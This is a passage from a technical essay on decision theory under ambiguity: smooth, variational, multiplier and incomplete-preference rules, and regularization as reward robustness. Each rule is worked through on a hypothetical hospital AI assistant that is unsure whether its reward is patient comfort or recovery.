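Alpha-maxmin ignores every candidate reward between the worst and the best. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002; journal version 2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that counts them all. It needs a probability μᵢ for each candidate Rᵢ. If Vᵢ is a policy's value under Rᵢ, the policy's score is

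Σ μᵢ · φ(Vᵢ),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is concave, its slope falls as values rise, so a point lost where the policy does badly matters more than a point gained where it does well. To express the score in points again, find the policy's certainty equivalent, the sure value with the same score. With equal weights and the square root as φ, the hospital assistant's policies compare as follows:

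| Policy | √V₁ | √V₂ | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.16 | 0 | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The assistant chooses C, and would do so for any weight on R1 between 0.29 and 0.63.

The rule applies φ only after averaging over ordinary risks, so the assistant is cautious about which reward is true but not about whether a drug will work. Suppose a drug works half the time and, when it works, is worth 8 points under either reward. Its expected value is 4 under both, so it ties with C.

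In the original model, the sum runs over possible probability distributions, such as the possible mixes of balls in Ellsberg's urn, and Vᵢ is a bet's expected utility under one of them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the urn holds 60 black balls or none. With the square root and a prize worth 1, the certainty equivalents are 0.33 for red, 0.17 for black, 0.62 for red or yellow and 0.67 for black or yellow. Red therefore ranks above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, which matches the choices people usually make.

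### Separating beliefs from attitude

Three axioms lead to the formula:

- When the agent bets on events with known probabilities, it maximizes expected utility. These choices reveal its utility function u, and so its attitude to risk.
- It also maximizes expected utility when it bets on which distribution is correct. Klibanoff and colleagues call such bets *second-order acts*. One example for the assistant would be a bet that pays 10 points if comfort was the goal. These choices reveal μ and a second utility function, v.
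- Its rankings of ordinary acts and second-order acts agree. For each distribution, take the sure amount that would be as good as the ordinary act if that distribution were correct. The agent treats the act like a second-order act that pays those amounts.

The function φ then converts u into v. It is concave if the agent dislikes risk more when betting on which distribution is correct than when betting at known odds.

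A fourth axiom keeps u and v fixed when the agent's information changes, so new evidence changes only μ. For example, if the designers' notes raise the weight on R1 from 0.5 to 0.7, A's certainty equivalent rises to 4.9 and the assistant switches to sedation without becoming less cautious. By contrast, maxmin's set of weights reflects both the agent's information and its caution.

Second-order acts are hard to observe, since people rarely bet on which probability distribution is correct. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula from preferences over ordinary acts. They also study the special case of an agent that believes data could reveal the correct distribution. The assistant isn't in that position if it can expect only more cases where comfort and recovery go together.

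### From the average to the worst case

If φ is linear, the rule maximizes expected reward and chooses A. Making φ more concave moves the choice gradually towards the worst case. This is easiest to see when the assistant chooses a treatment each day. With equal weights, the best plans are:

| φ(V) | Days of sedation (exercise on the rest) | Values under R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 100% | 10, 0 |
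| V to the power 0.9 | 88% | 8.82, 0.95 |
| √V | 56% | 5.56, 3.56 |
| log V | 50% | 5, 4 |
| −1/V | 47% | 4.72, 4.22 |
| Worst case (the limit) | 44% | 4.44, 4.44 |

Alpha-maxmin, by contrast, jumps straight from 100% to 44%. The logarithm row is Armstrong's "conservative mix", which is therefore a smooth ambiguity rule with equal weights.

Klibanoff and colleagues measure caution by the ratio −φ″/φ′, and prove that the rule approaches maxmin if this ratio grows without bound at every value. Using higher and higher roots of V for φ doesn't meet that condition. If a policy is worth 10 under one candidate and 1 under another, and the two have equal weight, its certainty equivalent falls only to 3.16, the geometric mean. Using −1/Vⁿ for φ, with ever larger n, brings the certainty equivalent down to 1. The limit is the worst case among all candidates with positive weight, so a candidate with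 a weight of one in a million matters as much in the limit as one with a weight of a half.

Like maxmin, the rule needs a common scale for the rewards. With a square-root φ, adding 5 to every value under R2 moves the choice from C to A. Unlike maxmin, it can also change the choice when every policy gains the same amount under both rewards. If each value rises by 50, A's certainty equivalent is 54.9 and C's is 54, so the assistant switches to A. Whether an agent should grow bolder as things improve is debatable. Only linear and exponential functions always prevent such a switch, and a cautious exponential φ is equivalent to the relative-entropy penalty in multiplier preferences.

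### What a definite μ adds, and what it costs

Counting every candidate avoids some odd choices. In the earlier example with ten candidates, alpha-maxmin preferred a policy that had value under only one of them to a policy that did well under nine. With equal weights and the square root, the smooth rule prefers the second policy, which has a certainty equivalent of 7.29, compared with 0.1 for the first.

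Extravagant candidates also have less influence if their weight is small. Suppose we add R3, the quiet-ward reward that values heavy sedation at 40, to the candidates and split the remaining weight equally between R1 and R2. The assistant keeps choosing C until R3's weight exceeds about 9%.

Optimization is often easier too. A policy's value is linear in its state-action frequencies, so with a concave φ the score is a concave function of them, and any local maximum is also a global one. If φ is also differentiable, a program can improve the policy by gradient ascent. A worst-case score has kinks where the worst candidate changes. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, replies that economists have still applied maxmin fruitfully in finance, and that the kinks help explain some puzzling market behaviour. For a short list of rewards, the linear program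 already solves the maxmin problem, so the smooth score's advantage matters mainly in large problems.

In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) apply the rule to machine learning, where the uncertainty is about which distribution produced the training data. Their μ is a probability distribution over possible data sources, which they infer from the data using Bayesian statistics. They optimize an approximate score with gradient methods and report good accuracy and stability on simulated and real data.

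This way of obtaining μ doesn't help distinguish R1 from R2. Both fit the training cases equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The starting weights can therefore decide what the assistant chooses. If the designers again list two versions of the comfort reward, with equal weights on all three candidates, A's certainty equivalent rises from 2.5 to 4.44 and the assistant switches to sedation.

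### Epstein's urns

Epstein objects mainly to the second axiom, which requires definite probabilities for bets on which distribution is correct. He describes two urns, each holding three balls. In the first, one ball is labelled r and each of the other two is labelled b or g, in unknown proportion. A ball drawn from this urn determines the contents of the second, which always includes one red ball. If the drawn ball is labelled r, the other two are one blue and one green. If it is labelled b, both are blue, and if it is labelled g, both are green.

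People who avoid ambiguity when betting on a colour would presumably do the same when betting on a label. The axiom rules this out if the possible distributions are the three possible contents of the second urn. Epstein adds that if people treat the two bets differently, they should be more averse to betting on the label, because the way the second urn is filled guarantees at least a 1/9 chance of blue, while the chance of drawing a b could be zero.

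He then questions the separation of beliefs from attitude. Suppose the first urn has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and people learn that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 g. A bet on b should now be more attractive, because it is less ambiguous. But b and g are still equally likely, so μ doesn't change. Only a change in φ could explain the new preference, yet φ is supposed to stay the same for each person. Epstein concludes that economists can't measure someone's φ with urn experiments and then use it to predict their investments.

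Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, answer that Epstein's states leave out relevant information. They include both draws in the state, so the uncertain distribution depends on what the first urn contains. In their version, that urn holds six balls, two of them labelled r, so there are five possible mixes of b and g. A concave φ then produces Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, and more strongly for the first. With equal weights on the five mixes, the square root as φ and a prize worth 1, the certainty equivalents are 0.333 for red, 0.312 for blue and 0.252 for the label b. Learning that the first urn contains at least one b and one g rules out two mixes and raises the certainty equivalent of blue to 0.327, with no change in φ.

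Epstein had anticipated this defence, arguing that if theorists can always enlarge the set of states, no behaviour could refute the second axiom, especially when the first urn exists only in someone's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the states must cover all the information a person has, which limits the theorist's freedom, and that experiments with two physical urns can test the axiom.

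I find the reply convincing for urns, but it leaves designers with a problem.

The true reward isn't drawn from an urn, so someone has to decide which uncertainty φ applies to. That decision can change what the assistant chooses, even when the beliefs and φ stay the same. Suppose the designers think the right weight on R1 is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. If they apply φ to each policy's expected value under each weighting, the certainty equivalents are 4.37 for A, 4.32 for B and 4 for C, so the assistant chooses A. If they first average the two weightings to 0.45 and then apply φ to each policy's value under each candidate reward, the certainty equivalents are 2.03, 2.42 and 4, so it chooses C.

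The two sides also disagree about diversification. Suppose two urns each hold 50 balls, some red and the rest blue, and were filled by people with no connection to each other. Epstein suggests that someone who dislikes ambiguity might see no benefit in tossing a coin to decide which urn to bet on, since neither bet offsets the other. The coin toss has no benefit under maxmin either. Klibanoff and colleagues think it does help, because it halves the exposure to each urn, much as an investor spreads money over unrelated shares. If each urn is equally likely to be 30% or 70% red, then under the square root a bet on red from one urn has a value of 0.479 and the coin toss has a value of 0.490. Klibanoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found evidence that ambiguity-averse people prefer this kind of diversification.

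### Why not simply average?

An agent with a definite μ could maximize expected reward. Klibanoff and colleagues originally defended extra caution by arguing that equal probabilities can rest on unequal information. For example, someone's best guess may be that a certain expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. That guess has much weaker evidence behind it than a 20% chance in a lottery, so the person may want to be more careful with it.

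Epstein tests this defence by imagining an announcement that μ is correct. The person's beliefs stay the same, so the model seems to imply that the person will still avoid the bet, despite now knowing every probability. He regards that as a mistake in handling probabilities, not a reasonable dislike of ambiguity. In their reply, Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the announcement does change μ if the states are fully specified. The person now knows the contents of the first urn, so μ puts all its weight on them, and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

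So even on the paper's account, an agent with well-established probabilities for its candidate rewards should average. The case for a concave φ depends on those probabilities being guesses. But the weaker the guesses, the stranger it is to let them determine the choice, as they do when a second version of R1 is added to the list. The rule seems best suited to cases where there is some evidence about the designers' intentions, but not enough to trust the probabilities fully.

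Armstrong cites diminishing returns in favour of a conservative mix, and these are a different reason for concavity. If each extra unit of comfort matters less than the last, the designers can build that into R1 itself. Doing so would also make the assistant cautious about the drug that works half the time, whereas φ does not.

### Sequential problems

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, extend the model to a series of decisions. Strzalecki (2013) gives the general form of such models: today's utility plus a discounted certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value. In the smooth version, the value of being in situation s is

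V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β · φ⁻¹( Σ μᵢ · φ(Eᵢ[V(s′)]) ) },

where β is the discount factor and Eᵢ is the average over the next situation s′ if model i is correct. The agent can plan backwards from the last decision, and its preferences are dynamically consistent.

Hayashi and Miao (2011), in *Intertemporal substitution and recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, generalize the model so that attitudes to risk, ambiguity and the timing of consumption can vary separately. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, analyse a version of this generalized model that economists have used to study asset prices. They use *policy iteration*, which repeatedly computes the value of the current policy and then improves its action in each situation. They prove that this method finds an optimal policy in finitely many steps if there are finitely many situations and actions, for a range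 of parameters that includes those used in the asset-price research.

These recursive models mainly concern uncertainty about what actions will do. When the uncertainty is about a fixed goal, applying φ to each day's reward separately would be a mistake, because it treats the goal as if it could change overnight, as taking the minimum each day does. Consider one day of sedation, worth 1 point of comfort, followed by one of exercise, worth 0.8 points of recovery. With the square root and no discounting, the two-day plan has a certainty equivalent of 0.90. Scoring each day separately gives it only 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, less than the 0.8 for two days of moderate treatment.

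Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes Under Ambiguity*, avoid the mistake by applying an exponential φ once, to the total expected cost of a policy. The planner never observes the costs, which can depend on an unknown parameter, just as the assistant never observes which reward is true. They prove that the best policy is also optimal for an ordinary Bayesian planner with a more pessimistic prior. An engineer can therefore search over priors and solve a standard planning problem for each.

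The hospital example has the same property with the square root. The plan with 56% sedation also maximizes expected reward when the weight on R1 is 4/9 instead of 1/2. But constant sedation has the same expected reward at that weight, so the engineer still needs the original score to choose between them.

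## Variational and multiplier preferences: robustness around a reference reward

Maxmin expected utility treats each weighting as either admissible or not. If the hospital assistant's weight set runs from 0.3 to 0.6, a weight of 0.3 on R1 counts in full and a weight of 0.29 doesn't count at all. Designers seldom know where to put such a boundary. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*, replaced it with a cost. Their *variational preferences* score a policy by

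min over q of [Σ qᵢ · Vᵢ + c(q)],

where q can be any weighting of the candidates, Vᵢ is the policy's value under candidate Rᵢ, and c(q) is the cost of using q. An implausible weighting has a high cost, so it lowers a policy's score only if the policy does very badly under it.

The cost function must be convex and equal 0 for at least one weighting. If it is 0 throughout a weight set W and infinite everywhere else, the rule is maxmin expected utility, which reduces to ordinary expected value when W contains only one weighting. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* explains that maxmin treats every weighting in the set as equally plausible, while variational preferences allow their plausibility to differ.

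### A weaker independence axiom

Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence keeps the agent's ranking fixed when it mixes all its options with any constant act, in any proportion. Maccheroni and colleagues keep the other axioms but require only *weak certainty independence*. For any acts f and g, constant acts h and k, and α strictly between 0 and 1,

if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, then αf + (1 − α)k ≽ αg + (1 − α)k.

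Swapping one constant act for another cannot reverse the ranking, but changing the proportion α can. Adding 50 points to every reward never changes the choice, while multiplying every reward by 100 may. An agent can therefore be more cautious when the stakes are higher, which maxmin does not allow.

In the plot of policies by their values under R1 and R2, certainty independence made the boundary of the region scoring 3 or more a straight line between A and a sure 3, but under the weaker axiom the boundary can curve. A line that touches the boundary still corresponds to a weighting q, and the penalty on q is the largest amount by which any policy's score exceeds its expected value under q.

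### Relative entropy as the cost

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already proposed a particular cost function in 2001. The agent starts from *reference weights* μ, its best guess, and measures how far another weighting q is from them by the relative entropy

R(q‖μ) = Σ qᵢ · log(qᵢ/μᵢ),

which is 0 when q equals μ and positive otherwise. *Multiplier preferences* use the cost θ · R(q‖μ). The number θ expresses how much the agent trusts its reference weights, so a higher θ means less caution.

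The minimum has a closed form. At the least favourable weighting, shifting a little weight from one candidate to another must leave the total unchanged, which requires Vᵢ + θ log(qᵢ/μᵢ) to be the same number for every candidate. Solving for q gives the tilted weights

qᵢ = μᵢ · exp(−Vᵢ/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ μᵢ · exp(−Vᵢ/θ).

Putting these back into Vᵢ + θ log(qᵢ/μᵢ) gives −θ log Z for every candidate. The policy's score is the q-weighted average of that constant, so

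score = −θ log Σ μᵢ · exp(−Vᵢ/θ).

With equal reference weights, the hospital policies score as follows:

| θ | A | B | C | Tilted weight on R1 when scoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.55 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 12.2 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 4.75 | 3.84 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Infinite | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

At θ = 5, A has an expected value of only 1.19 under the tilted weights, but the penalty for moving that far from equal weights adds 1.64. The assistant chooses C until θ reaches about 12.2, and A above that. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) compares the tilting to Murphy's law because it makes bad outcomes more probable.

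The score is also a policy's certainty equivalent under the smooth ambiguity rule with φ(V) = −exp(−V/θ).

Caution now depends on the stakes. If every value in the example were a tenth as large, A would score 0.475 and C 0.4 at θ = 5, so the assistant would choose A. If it can pick a treatment each day, the share of days on which it sedates rises gradually with θ, from 44% when θ is close to 0 to 51% at θ = 5, 60% at θ = 12.2 and 100% once θ passes about 45.

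Hansen and Sargent also studied a version that limits relative entropy instead of penalizing it. This version is maxmin expected utility over the set of weights within the limit. For example, a limit of 0.33 allows weights on R1 from 0.12 to 0.88. Economists mostly use the penalty because it makes their models easier to solve.

### Why relative entropy?

Relative entropy is one of many measures of distance between probabilities that give variational preferences. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that if at least three candidates matter to the agent's choices, multiplier preferences are exactly the variational preferences that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle (plus a technical condition that holds automatically for a finite list). This familiar axiom therefore singles out relative entropy. Maccheroni and colleagues had doubted that any meaningful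 axiom would, and regarded relative entropy mainly as a convenient formula.

The proof first uses the sure-thing principle and the other axioms to show that the agent ranks policies by Σ μᵢ · φ(Vᵢ) for some increasing φ. Weak certainty independence implies that adding k points to every value never changes the ranking, so φ(x + k) must equal a(k) · φ(x) + b(k), with a(k) positive. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation. Uncertainty aversion rules out the exponentials that favour ambiguity, which leaves −exp(−x/θ) and the linear case.

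The hospital example has only two candidates, too few for the theorem to apply. Maxmin with weights from 0.3 to 0.6 satisfies all of Strzalecki's axioms, because with two candidates the sure-thing principle adds almost nothing to monotonicity. A designer who wants to justify the entropy formula from the axioms therefore needs more than two candidates.

Multiplier preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, which the usual choices from Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate. They therefore cannot produce those choices if the states are the colours of the ball. But they do explain the usual preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn example, because they treat known odds differently from unknown ones.

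Without known odds for comparison, this caution looks the same as ordinary dislike of risk. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Strzalecki compares someone with the utility function −exp(−x) and no concern about ambiguity with someone who has linear utility and θ = 1. The two make identical choices unless the options include lotteries with known probabilities. Likewise, an auditor who saw the assistant choose only among A, B and C could not tell whether it was cautious only about its goal or about all risks. The auditor could tell by offering it the drug that works half the time. At θ = 5, an assistant with multiplier preferences values the drug at 4, while one with an equally strong ordinary dislike of risk values it at 2.55.

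Hansen and Sargent (2023) add that the agent may doubt its models as well as the weights on them. So far, the assistant has trusted the prediction that the drug works half the time. If it applies the entropy penalty to that prediction instead, at θ = 5 it plans as if the drug worked only 17% of the time, and the drug's score falls to 2.55.

### An adversary that changes the reward

Designers often have only one learned reward and suspect it is somewhat wrong. They can still get a kind of robustness by penalizing a policy for moving away from a *reference policy*. Chatbot developers do this with the original chatbot as the reference.

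Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy trained with such a penalty is also optimal for a worst-case reward. In their model, an adversary changes the reward to hurt the agent but is penalized for departing from the original. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived exactly which changes the adversary can make.

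The argument is short for a single decision. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, π₀(a) its probability under the reference policy, and r(a) the reference reward. The agent maximizes

Σ π(a) · r(a) − λ · R(π‖π₀),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Now suppose an adversary sees π and subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action, subject to the limit

Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

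Because the logarithm is concave, an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. So

Σ π(a) · log[π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) / π(a)] ≤ log Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 0.

The left side equals Σ π(a) · Δ(a)/λ − R(π‖π₀), so the adversary can lower the agent's expected reward by at most λ · R(π‖π₀). Choosing Δ(a) = λ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) lowers it by exactly this amount. The penalized objective is therefore the agent's worst-case expected reward against this adversary.

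The best penalized policy makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ). Suppose the assistant's reference reward is R1, its reference policy uses A, B and C equally often, and λ = 5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reward (R1) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Probability under the best penalized policy | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adversary's change to the reward | −3.68 | +6.32 | +2.32 |
| Reward after the change | 6.32 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

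The adversary makes all three treatments equally good, so the assistant can't gain by switching. Every policy is therefore optimal under the worst-case reward, so an engineer can't recover the policy from that reward alone.

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), the designer works in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible errors in the reward and setting the penalty to the largest expected loss that any of them could cause. Planning with such a penalty converges at the same rate as ordinary planning. The link between caution and training penalties extends beyond rewards. Bariletto and colleagues interpret common ways of training a model for the worst plausible data as versions of economists' ambiguity-averse rules, including variational preferences.

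### Which errors the penalty covers

The limit on the adversary lets it lower one action's reward only if it raises another's. It allows a reward that lowers A by 3 points and raises B and C by 3, but not one that lowers A by 3 and leaves B and C unchanged. Under that second reward, the policy in the table earns 5.71, less than the guaranteed 6.32.

The other hospital reward, R2, is not covered at any penalty strength, because a covered reward must average at least as much as R1 over the reference policy. R1 averages 4.67 and R2 averages 4. If recovery were the true goal, the penalized policy would earn 1.59, while C would earn 4.

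Adding 5 points to every value under R2 doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, but it brings R2 within the limit once λ exceeds about 5.4. So this guarantee also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward. Brekelmans and colleagues identify a similar problem in earlier work on the *entropy bonus*, which rewards an agent for randomizing. The bonus leads to the same policy as a penalty for departing from uniform randomness, but the two objectives differ by a constant. Using the bonus to define the covered rewards made it seem that agents were not robust even to the reward they trained on, and that more randomizing could make them less robust. Using the penalty instead reverses both conclusions.

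The guarantee is more useful for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose a chatbot gave an answer one time in a million before tuning, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10λ. The limit allows this error if the model also underrates every other answer by just 0.022λ. Developers have the least evidence about rare answers, so it makes sense to allow for large errors there.

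In a series of decisions, the adversary faces a separate limit in each situation. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes but guarantees less reward. Separate limits also have the flaw of rectangularity, because the goal can change from one ward to the next.

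Raising λ moves the agent towards its reference policy, which may not be safe. If the hospital had always sedated nearly everyone, a very strong penalty would make the assistant do the same.

### Choosing theta

The value of θ is meaningful only relative to the reward scale, because θ is measured in the same units as reward. If designers triple every reward, they must also triple θ to keep the same choices.

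Strzalecki suggests measuring θ with Ellsberg's two urns. We can infer someone's attitude to risk from what they would pay for a bet on the known urn, and then infer θ from how much less they would pay for the same bet on the unknown urn. Designers could choose θ in a similar way. A known even chance of 10 points or 0 is worth 5 points to the assistant. If designers think an equally weighted gamble on the true goal, such as policy A, should be worth 1 point less, θ is 12.2, and if they think it should be worth about 2.2 points less, θ is 5.

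Economists also use *detection-error probabilities* to choose θ. For a trial value of θ, they calculate the tilted probabilities and estimate how often a statistical test on the available data would confuse them with the reference probabilities. A high error rate means the data could not have ruled out the tilted version, so guarding against it is reasonable. A very low rate suggests raising θ. Relative entropy suits this method because, as *Robust estimation and control under commitment* explains, it can identify models that are hard to distinguish from the reference model.

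Suppose the designers had recorded the true goal on ten earlier wards, and that each ward's goal was an independent draw with the same chance of being comfort. For policy A at θ = 5, they would use the records to test whether that chance is 50% or 12%. Choosing whichever fits the records better would be wrong 8% of the time, averaged over the two possibilities. At θ = 12.2, the test is between 50% and 31%, and the error rate is 27%. Designers who considered an 8% error rate too low would choose a θ above 5.

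But the assistant's training cases contain no such records. R1 and R2 predict the same data, so a test between them has a 50% error rate at every θ, and the method gives no reason to stop short of the full worst case. It can help with noise in a reward model, where more data would reveal the mistake, but not with the ambiguity between comfort and recovery. For that, the designers have to judge for themselves how many points to give up.

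### When the reference is wrong

The main weakness of these rules is that they protect an agent only when its reference weights are roughly right. Suppose the designers mistakenly put a reference weight of 0.95 on comfort. At θ = 5, A now scores 8.61 and the assistant sedates its patients. It would choose C only if θ were below about 1.3, compared with 12.2 under equal weights. Maxmin over every weighting still chooses C because it doesn't use reference weights.

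A possible remedy in Strzalecki's 2008 draft is to use a set of reference weightings and penalize distance from the nearest one. If the references give comfort a weight between 0.3 and 0.6 and θ = 5, A scores 1.50, B scores 1.92 and C scores 4. The agent no longer depends on a single guess, and weightings just outside the set still count, though with a penalty. The designers still have to choose the set, but a small mistake about its boundary now matters less.

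Like the other rules, this one cannot guard against a reward missing from the designers' list, such as one that values patients' consent. A penalty for departing from a reference policy doesn't need a list, so it can offer some protection, particularly if the hospital's existing practice already respects consent.

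## Incomplete preferences, inertia and E-admissibility

Maxmin, alpha-maxmin, the smooth rule and variational preferences all rank every pair of policies, however little the assistant knows about its goal. Theories of *incomplete preference* let the assistant leave a pair unranked when its candidate rewards order the two policies differently.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a leading version in 1986. *Knightian Decision Theory* removed the completeness axiom from Anscombe and Aumann's framework to make precise Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Under the resulting *unanimity rule*, one policy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every weighting in the set W.

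If every weighting is admissible, the rule ranks no two of the three hospital policies. A beats C only when the weight on R1 is above 0.4, B beats C only when it is below 0.5, and A beats B only when it is above 4/9. Being unranked is different from being tied. If A and C were equally good, one extra point for C under both rewards would make C better, but the improved C, worth 5 under both, is still unranked against A, which beats it only when the weight on R1 is above 0.5. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the term *preferential gap* for a pair that stays unranked after such an improvement.

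The assistant still has to choose a treatment for the patients. To settle such choices, Bewley adds an assumption of *inertia*: there is a status quo, and the agent leaves it only for an alternative it prefers. If C is the status quo and every weighting remains admissible, the assistant keeps C. The table shows what the assistant chooses as the weight set narrows, under inertia and under three rules that need no status quo.

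| Weights on R1 | Inertia, starting from C | Inertia, starting from B | Maximal | E-admissible | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | C | B | A, B, C | A, B | C |
| 0.42 to 0.6 | A | B | A, B | A, B | A |
| 0.42 to 0.48 | A or B | B | A, B | A, B | A |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | A | A | A | A | A |

With weights from 0.42 to 0.6, an assistant that starts from C moves to sedation, while one with the same beliefs and values that starts from B keeps its patients exercising. With weights from 0.42 to 0.48, both A and B beat C, and inertia doesn't determine which one to move to.

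### Maximality and E-admissibility

A policy is *maximal* if no single alternative beats it under every admissible weighting. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in the 1970s, is stricter and requires the policy to be best under at least one admissible weighting.

E-admissibility and maximality disagree about C when every weighting is admissible. A and B both have an expected value of 4.44 when the weight on R1 is 4/9, and at any other weight one of them exceeds 4.44. C has an expected value of 4, so it is never the best policy and isn't E-admissible. It is still maximal because neither A nor B beats it at every weight.

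Someone who favours E-admissibility can argue that no opinion about the goal would justify choosing C. But the assistant doesn't know whether A or B is better, and if it guesses A and the goal was recovery, it scores 4 points less than it would have with C. For an agent that can't check its guess, this risk seems a good reason not to rule out C.

E-admissibility allows some compromises. One worth 7 under R1 and 5 under R2 would be the best policy at equal weights, with an expected value of 6. C fails because its values are too low. The disagreement also disappears if the assistant can randomize, because choosing A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9 has a higher expected value than C under both rewards.

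*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defines both rules for an agent with several utility functions. Its version of E-admissibility accepts an option only if it is best under one of the listed functions; being best under a weighted average of them is not enough. This version would reject even the course worth 7 and 5, because A is best under R1 and B is best under R2. A designer who wants to allow good compromises needs the version that includes weighted averages.

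Benavoli and his co-authors also note that both rules are *path independent* when there are finitely many options. An agent can discard the options it rejects from one part of a list, then compare those it keeps with the rest of the list, and reach the same result as if it had considered every option at once. Minimax regret lacks this property, which is why adding the heavier sedation E changed its choice from C to A.

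### Many utility functions instead of many probabilities

Bewley's agent has one utility function and many probabilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove the counterpart for an agent with many utility functions. Suppose its preferences over lotteries are reflexive and transitive, and satisfy the independence and continuity axioms of expected utility theory, but may be incomplete. If the set of prizes is a compact metric space, which includes any finite set, there is a set U of utility functions such that

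p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

U is the set of candidate rewards, and each policy is a lottery over what may happen on the ward. The assistant prefers one policy to another only when the first has at least as high an expected reward under every candidate in U. Comparing the policies under every weighted average of the candidates gives the same ranking, since a policy that does at least as well under R1 and R2 also does at least as well under any average of them.

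The theorem doesn't require the rewards to share a scale. Each comparison uses only one utility function, so adding 5 to R2 or tripling it changes nothing. Engineers can therefore use the learned rewards as they are, whereas with Maccheroni's theorem about the worst case over utility functions, they have to find the scales elsewhere. As with E-admissibility, the rewards need common units again if the designers narrow the weights, but they never need a common zero.

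Dubra and colleagues also show that U is unique in a well-defined sense. Different sets can still represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of R1 and R2 to a set that contains both doesn't change the preferences it represents. An auditor who knew all of the assistant's preferences could therefore work out which policies its candidates agree on, but not the exact list of candidates.

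Infinite problems can need stronger assumptions. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a standard continuity axiom is enough when the space of options has countable dimension, but not when the dimension is uncountable. A hospital with finitely many situations and treatments doesn't need the stronger assumptions.

### How caution turns unanimity into maxmin

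Unanimity and maxmin can use the same weight set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) connects the two rules by giving a decision-maker two rankings. The first contains *objectively rational* preferences, which the decision-maker could convince any reasonable person to share. It follows the unanimity rule and may be incomplete. The second contains *subjectively rational* preferences, meaning that nobody could convince the decision-maker they are wrong. It must be complete because the decision-maker eventually has to choose.

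Two axioms link the rankings:

- *Consistency*: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- *Caution*: if an uncertain act g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

These conditions and the standard axioms for each ranking all hold exactly when the second ranking follows maxmin expected utility over the same set of probabilities that defines the first.

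To see why, suppose the weights on R1 run from 0.3 to 0.6, so that A's expected value runs from 3 to 6. A is better than a sure 2.9 under every weighting, so Consistency requires the assistant to find A at least as good. A is worse than a sure 3.1 when the weight is 0.3, so the weightings don't unanimously favour A, and Caution favours the sure amount. The same reasoning applies to any sure amount below or above 3, so A must be worth exactly 3, its lowest expected value.

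Gilboa and Schmeidler had to assume uncertainty aversion to derive maxmin, but here it follows from Caution. The approach also explains the reversal in which maxmin ranked C above A but ranked a mixture of A and B above a mixture of C and B. Unanimity never reverses a ranking this way, because mixing both policies with B shrinks the difference between them without changing its sign under any weighting. The reversal occurs because the assistant had no objective reason to rank C above A. That ranking was a default decision, which Gilboa and colleagues consider a poor foundation for further inferences.

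They compare the two rankings to criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits if it can't establish guilt, while a civil court has no such default and must decide for one side. Inertia resembles the criminal court, with the status quo as its default. Maxmin instead completes the ranking by favouring certainty. If C is the status quo, the two rules agree, because under both the agent abandons C only for a policy whose lowest expected value is above 4. If sedation is the status quo and every weighting is admissible, the agent continues sedation under inertia and switches to C under maxmin.

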